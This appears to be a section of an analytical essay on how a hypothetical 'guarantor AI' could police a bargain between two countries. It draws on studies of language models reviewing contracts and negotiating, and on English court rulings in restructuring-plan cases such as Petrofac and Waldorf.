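All of these defenses depend on the AI's judgment. The closest evidence on how good that judgment is comes from tests of language models on ordinary contracts. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five OpenAI models could identify clauses in online terms of service that were unfair to users. The models found 89 to 92 percent of the unfair clauses, but only 29 to 43 percent of the clauses they flagged were unfair. The most precise model, o3-mini, wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the fair clauses.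 If one in ten of North's proposals contained a disguised transfer, a guarantor AI with o3-mini's error rates would catch about nine of the ten disguised transfers in every 100 proposals, but it would also stop about 13 or 14 honest proposals.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more precise. Training on labeled examples also helps. BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored 89 percent on both measures after such training. However, its test had equal numbers of fair and unfair clauses, which makes false alarms less of a problem.

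Disguised transfers are probably harder to find than standard unfair clauses. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 kinds of contract risk and found them significantly less accurate on longer and less common clauses. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) describes a test that plants damaging edits in contracts. Its guidelines classify changing a promise that employees "shall receive overtime pay" into one that they may receive it if management decides as a legal contradiction. They don't count a change from "will comply" with employment laws to "shall make reasonable efforts to comply", because it only weakens the commitment. North would probably choose an edit that only weakens a commitment.

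Models can also disagree about what a rule means. European law treats a contract term that was not individually negotiated as unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates "a significant imbalance" in rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), two models turned this rule into formal logic. GLM-5.1 counted a term as not individually negotiated if it met either of two conditions, while Kimi-K2.5 required both. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models tried to identify a clause hidden from each of 119 commercial contracts. They were right 93.6 percent of the time when the hidden clause was the usual default. A bargain between North and South would have few usual defaults for a model to rely on.

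*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a bundled transfer. A scripted buyer offered the full asking price but added an extreme condition to the contract, such as a right to refunds for a century. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B, acting as sellers, consistently noticed the condition and refused. The test was small, and any careful reader would reject its conditions. None of these studies tests whether a model can recognize a disguised transfer in an amendment to an existing bargain, where it might have to notice that the proposer had lowered the baseline or gained control of monitoring.

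### Can they find a better deal?

A guarantor AI that rejects a disguised transfer should be able to suggest an honest alternative. In Hale and Gratch (2026), *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, 164 people played a seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey with an angry customer played by GPT-4o. Some had a GPT-5 mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI mediator seemed to help them find more valuable deals, but the difference was only marginally significant. Talks failed in 47 percent of disputes with the AI mediator, 58 percent with a human mediator and 54 percent with no mediator, but these differences could be due to chance.

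Both kinds of mediator could see what each side had said it cared about. Language models that have to discover this often miss gains. Liu and colleagues had models negotiate 160 purchases, rentals and similar deals with several terms besides price. The agreements captured an average of 57 to 67 percent of the possible joint surplus, depending on the model. For every model, at most 8.9 percent of the agreements came close to the maximum and also gave each side a reasonable share. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal result. A guarantor AI that chooses an equal split because it seems safe can miss a deal that gives both countries more.

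*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) examined who decides what goes to a vote. Copies of one model represented three groups, each copy instructed to get the most for its own group. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played twice under each voting rule, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority voting, and each of those 15 made at least one group worse off. Only two passed when unanimity was required, and both helped all three groups.

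In a second experiment, plans needed unanimous approval, and one representative alone chose the final offer. In one game, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second group's representative asked for a plan that would give them 51, 58 and 60. The first group's representative instead proposed one that would give them 77, 33 and 71, and the second vetoed it. In all 60 games, the representative with something to lose had asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered such a plan only six times. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one that benefited everyone 31 times. The voters approved every offer that helped everyone and vetoed all 83 that would have left a group with fewer points than a failed vote would.

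The proposers in these games could see every payoff, and the voters could see their own, so nobody could disguise a transfer. But the games show how a veto can protect South from a bad package without getting it a good one. Two of the four plans helped everyone, and the proposers chose one of those only about as often as they would have by picking at random. A guarantor AI could put South's own request to a vote. In all 60 games, that request would have been a mutual gain.

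## How English courts apply a no-worse-off test

A stubborn principal can veto a good change. English judges have dealt with this problem since 2020 in cases about companies that can't pay their debts. They can impose new terms on creditors who voted against those terms, as long as those creditors end up no worse off. The judgments show how a no-loss test works when a lot of money depends on it.

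### Overruling a creditor's vote

The judges' power comes from Part 26A of the *Companies Act 2006*. A company in financial trouble proposes a restructuring plan, which changes what it owes its creditors. Creditors vote in classes based on their legal rights. Secured creditors, for example, can claim particular assets if the company fails, while unsecured creditors share whatever is left. A class approves the plan if at least 75 percent of its voting creditors, measured by the value of what they are owed, support it. The plan takes effect only if a judge then approves it.

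A judge can also approve a plan that one or more classes have rejected, which lawyers call a cross-class cram-down, if it meets two conditions in the Act. First, nobody in a dissenting class may be any worse off than in the "relevant alternative", meaning whatever the court thinks would most likely happen without the plan. Second, at least one class with something at stake in that alternative must have approved the plan.

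The High Court used this power to approve at least twelve plans between 2024 and late 2025, according to Chambers' *Court delivers Poundland restructuring plan*. In 2026 it imposed a plan for the retailer Poundstretcher on six dissenting classes, according to Chambers' *Poundstretcher Limited High Court sanctions retail restructuring plan* (2026).

### Which losses count

In *Saipem SpA & Ors v Petrofac Limited & Anor* (2025), the appeal judges Snowden, Zacaroli and Floyd ruled on a restructuring plan for Petrofac, which designs, builds and runs energy facilities. Petrofac owed $909 million to secured creditors and perhaps $3 billion to others. Much of the unsecured debt came from a loss-making fixed-price contract to expand a refinery in Thailand, which Petrofac had taken on with two competitors, Saipem and Samsung. Each of the three could be made to pay the others' shares of the losses.

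Saipem and Samsung argued before the trial judge, Marcus Smith, that the relevant alternative was a rival plan of their own, which would have paid them $25 million in cash. On appeal they dropped this argument and accepted that the alternative was liquidation, in which Petrofac would close and sell its assets to pay creditors. The table uses the lower of the valuers' estimates.

| Creditors | Share of claims recovered in liquidation | Share recovered under the plan |
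|---|---|---|
| Secured creditors | 24.3 percent | 28.8 percent |
| Samsung, on its claim against the main operating company | 6.9 percent | 10.2 percent |
| Saipem, Samsung and the Thai customer, on their other claims | Nothing | 1.4 percent |

Petrofac had set Samsung's 10.2 percent at 110 percent of the valuers' higher estimate for a liquidation, presumably to be sure of passing the test. Secured creditors voted unanimously for the plan. Saipem, Samsung and the Thai customer voted against it, and Smith imposed it on them in May 2025.

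Saipem and Samsung said they would be worse off in another way. If Petrofac closed, they would win some of its future business, and they valued the profits at about $340 million. Smith accepted that this was much more than they could get under the plan, but considered it too remote to count.

Snowden and colleagues agreed that it didn't count, but for a different reason. They found no basis in the Act for a test of remoteness, and Smith hadn't explained how a court would apply one. On their reading, the court compares what a creditor's existing rights would be worth in the relevant alternative with what the plan offers in exchange for them. Saipem and Samsung had no right to stop Petrofac competing with them, so the plan took none away. If a plan does remove a right, the court has to value it, even if it is a right against somebody else, such as a guarantor of the company's debts. The judge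 can consider any wider harm later, when deciding whether the plan is fair.

The same rule prevents companies from counting vague benefits. In a 2023 case, a company argued that its plan would help the tax authority because the company would survive and keep paying tax. The judge refused to count this benefit, and Snowden and colleagues endorsed his approach.

A guarantor AI could count the same kinds of loss as the courts do. Suppose the better method gives North and South 60 units each, but also lets North take over export sales outside the bargain that had earned South 12 units. South ends up 2 units worse off overall. The amendment would pass such a test, because the original terms give South no right to those sales, and the AI would have to decide separately whether the loss mattered. If the terms gave both countries control of the monitoring system and North asked for sole control,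 the AI would have to value what South was giving up. But a test limited to rights would not cover the strength that North could build by spending its own share.

### Passing the test is only the start

For a few years, a plan that passed the test could give some creditors almost nothing. In 2021 Snowden, then a High Court judge, ruled on a plan for the Virgin Active gyms. He held that, in deciding whether a plan shared its benefits fairly, a court didn't need to consider creditors who would get nothing in the relevant alternative. Lawyers call these creditors "out of the money". Hogan Lovells' *Out of the money, but not down and out* reports that token payments to them became the default.

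The Court of Appeal's decision in *AGPS Bondco plc* (2024), usually known as Adler, began to change this. The court overturned a plan that treated a dissenting class differently from creditors who would have ranked equally with it in an insolvency. Snowden, by then an appeal judge, wrote that a plan must pass the no-worse-off test, but that a judge must also ask how the plan divides the value it creates beyond the relevant alternative.

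In April 2025 the court considered a plan that gave the utility Thames Water more time to pay its debts. It let the plan stand but rejected the company's argument that out-of-the-money creditors never deserve a share of the benefits. It accepted that giving them no share may sometimes be fair.

Snowden and colleagues explained in Petrofac why there can't be a fixed rule for sharing a plan's benefits. In a liquidation the business would close, so no group of creditors would own its value as a going concern. If the secured creditors wanted to keep it running free of other creditors' claims, they would normally have to persuade those creditors to give them up. Parliament allowed judges to override a veto to prevent its unjustified use, not to let the creditors who approve a plan take an inequitable share of the benefits. The judges didn't adopt any of the formulas that bargaining theorists propose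 for dividing a surplus, but wanted to see a real attempt to negotiate a reasonable compromise.

### New money as a hidden benefit

The main dispute in Petrofac was over payments to investors. The valuers estimated that the company would be worth at least $1.5 billion once the plan had removed its debts, compared with $250 million in a liquidation. The plan therefore preserved or created about $1.25 billion. Existing creditors would get shares and cash worth $329 million for giving up all their claims. Investors who supplied $350 million of new money, including a $131 million loan at 9.75 percent interest, would get shares worth about $1 billion.

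Some of these investors were also secured creditors. They would supply $187.5 million and get back shares and debt worth about $500 million, which they could sell immediately.

Snowden and colleagues treated a market return for investors who rescue a company as a cost of the plan, like legal fees. But if the company pays well above the market price and invites existing creditors to invest, the excess is a benefit of the plan, and the company has to show that it has divided this benefit fairly. If other investors would have supplied the same money for $600 million of shares instead of $1 billion, the $400 million excess would be larger than the $329 million going to all the existing creditors together.

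Smith had approved the price because Petrofac's position was precarious and the investors would have walked away from a worse deal. The appeal judges found two mistakes in this reasoning. First, the investors would pay only if the plan went ahead, so they would be investing in a company with almost no debt. Second, their refusal to take less showed only what those particular investors wanted. One of them, the investment firm Nut Tree, managed funds that had bought Petrofac's secured debt so cheaply that they stood to make some profit even in a liquidation, so it could risk holding out.

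Petrofac offered no expert evidence on the market price and couldn't show that it had asked anyone what they would charge to invest after the restructuring. In December 2024 it had agreed how many shares the investors would get, using a notional company value of $351 million. The number didn't change when the valuers later valued the company at $1.5 billion or more. For the same reason, a $7.1 million fee for the work of some secured creditors, payable in shares, rose in value to between $24 million and $30 million.

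Petrofac argued that the terms were unlikely to be so generous, since some secured creditors had turned down the chance to invest. The judges called this a legitimate point but noted that nobody knew those creditors' reasons. They also doubted that offering Saipem and Samsung the same terms would make the plan fair, since both companies would have to invest more money to get their share.

On 1 July 2025 the Court of Appeal set aside Petrofac's plan because the company had to justify how the plan divided the benefits and hadn't done so. The court had no evidence from which to work out what the fair price would have been, so it didn't decide the case afresh (*Press Summary*, 2025).

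A guarantor AI could put the same burden on a proposer. When North charged 20 units for a repair that cost it 8, it kept 12 units of the repair's benefit without anyone's agreement. The AI could refuse that price unless North showed that someone else would charge as much.

### Waldorf's two plans

Waldorf Production, a North Sea oil and gas company, had two main unsecured creditors. It owed windfall taxes to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, and $29.5 million to Capricorn Energy for an earlier acquisition. Under its first plan, each would get 5 percent of what it was owed, and the secured bondholders would be repaid later but get better protection. Waldorf hadn't seriously negotiated with either unsecured creditor. Before the hearing, the two offered to settle for 15 percent, but the company and a committee of bondholders rejected the offer out of hand.

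In *Waldorf Production UK Plc, Re*, Hildyard (2025) refused to approve the plan. He accepted that the plan met the conditions for a cram-down and that the relevant alternative was a formal insolvency, as Stephenson (2025) reports in *English Court Refuses to Approve Waldorf Production's Restructuring Plan*. But he found that the company hadn't shown that 5 percent was what these creditors might reasonably have won in a negotiation. Taylor Wessing's *English court refuses to sanction Waldorf Production's restructuring plan* (2025) adds that companies don't have to negotiate first, but will find it harder to prove a plan fair if they haven't.

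Waldorf had predicted it would run out of cash by early September 2025. It kept trading, and a week after the refusal a larger company, Harbour Energy, offered $205 million for most of the group. The insolvency that the court had thought most likely didn't happen. Restructuring GlobalView's *Waldorf another UK restructuring plan is declined sanction* (2025) notes that objectors in several cases have argued that the real alternative was a better plan, and that no court has accepted this. It suggests judges may think there is no time to arrange another deal before the money runs out. In Waldorf there was time, and a better plan followed. A buyer might not have appeared for another company, but the case shows that the relevant alternative is a forecast, and that the proposer has reasons to make it look grim.

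Waldorf also asked the Supreme Court to overturn the approach in Thames Water and Petrofac. The court agreed to a February 2026 hearing, but Waldorf withdrew its appeal in December 2025 after reaching a deal with everyone except HMRC. So the Supreme Court didn't rule on whether passing the no-worse-off test should be enough.

The second plan divided Harbour's money and gave HMRC and Capricorn 14 percent each, compared with at most 0.1 percent in an insolvency. Capricorn now supported the plan. HMRC, which had declined to attend a two-day mediation, still objected because Harbour would inherit the group's past tax losses. Harbour could set these losses against later profits, and expected to save about $900 million in tax. HMRC argued that the lost tax made it worse off.

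Green (2026), in *Waldorf Production UK Plc*, followed Petrofac and ruled that the tax losses fell outside the no-worse-off test, because the plan altered only HMRC's right to collect the unpaid windfall taxes. But he thought they mattered to fairness, since Harbour was buying the companies largely to use those losses. He therefore looked at the plan's overall effect on public finances. The estimates changed with each correction:

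| Assumption | Effect of the plan on public finances |
|---|---|
| In an insolvency, nobody buys the two companies with most of the tax losses | Loss of $825 million |
| Somebody buys them, so the public loses that tax with or without the plan | Loss of $33.2 million |
| The experts also correct the tax treatment of a lease | Loss of $17.9 million |
| Harbour also gets only 90 percent of the expected tax relief on future losses | Gain of $3 million |

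HMRC's own expert had produced the first two figures, and HMRC accepted that a buyer was likely. Green found that Harbour probably couldn't use all the losses, so the public would be no worse off and probably better off. He approved the plan on 5 May 2026. *Re Waldorf Production UK plc*, by Dunstone, Vaswani and Winters (2026), who advised the bondholders, reports that he refused HMRC permission to appeal later that month. As in Petrofac, the result depended on valuation evidence. If the two companies had been unlikely to find a buyer in an insolvency, Green would have had to decide whether a plan that cost the public hundreds of millions of dollars could be fair.

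The two plans cost more than $62 million to pursue, of which Harbour agreed to pay $30 million. Under the second plan, HMRC and Capricorn stood to get about $16 million between them, and the bondholders who weren't already certain of full repayment stood to get about $10 million more than in an insolvency. HMRC and Capricorn had been willing to take 15 percent a year earlier.

### A failing company and a growing country

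Petrofac had promised its creditors full payment. The court could treat a payment of 1.4 percent as no loss only because the company couldn't keep that promise and a liquidation would have paid them nothing. An AI that can still uphold the original terms has no reason to compare an amendment with the collapse of the bargain, and doing so would allow North's demand for (80, 20). Adding a fairness test probably wouldn't protect South, because (80, 20) would give each country half of the 20 units that a collapse would destroy.

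The courts' approach suits a guarantor AI that can no longer hold North to the bargain. North might then demand (89, 11), which leaves South one unit better off than a collapse would. The AI could still refuse because North would be taking 19 of the 20 units saved by avoiding a collapse.

Part 26A is also available only when the company is in financial difficulty, or likely to be, and the difficulty threatens its business. North is in the position of a creditor that has simply grown richer, and such a creditor can't use Part 26A to demand a larger share.

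Another difference is that the courts accept the relevant alternative as it stands, even if the company made it worse. In October 2022, a few months after the government announced the windfall tax, Waldorf paid a dividend of $76 million. Green shared Hildyard's concerns about the payment, but still compared the second plan with the insolvency that Waldorf faced. Refusing the plan would have punished creditors who weren't responsible for the dividend, and the plan let them benefit from any legal claims over it. A guarantor AI that accepted the baseline this way would reward North for slowing its factories before it proposed new terms.

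Judges can also get evidence that an AI might be unable to get. Directors commit an offence if they fail to disclose their own interests in a plan, and lawyers can cross-examine the other side's witnesses. In Waldorf, an HMRC tax specialist accepted under cross-examination that Harbour probably couldn't use all the losses. North could refuse to let an AI question its officials or inspect its accounts, unless the original terms required North to cooperate.

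Even with this evidence, judges make mistakes. Smith heard Petrofac's witnesses and found that the new money was competitively priced. Six weeks later, three appeal judges ruled that he had asked the wrong question. A guarantor AI could make the same kind of mistake, and nobody could correct it unless the principals had set up something like an appeal court.
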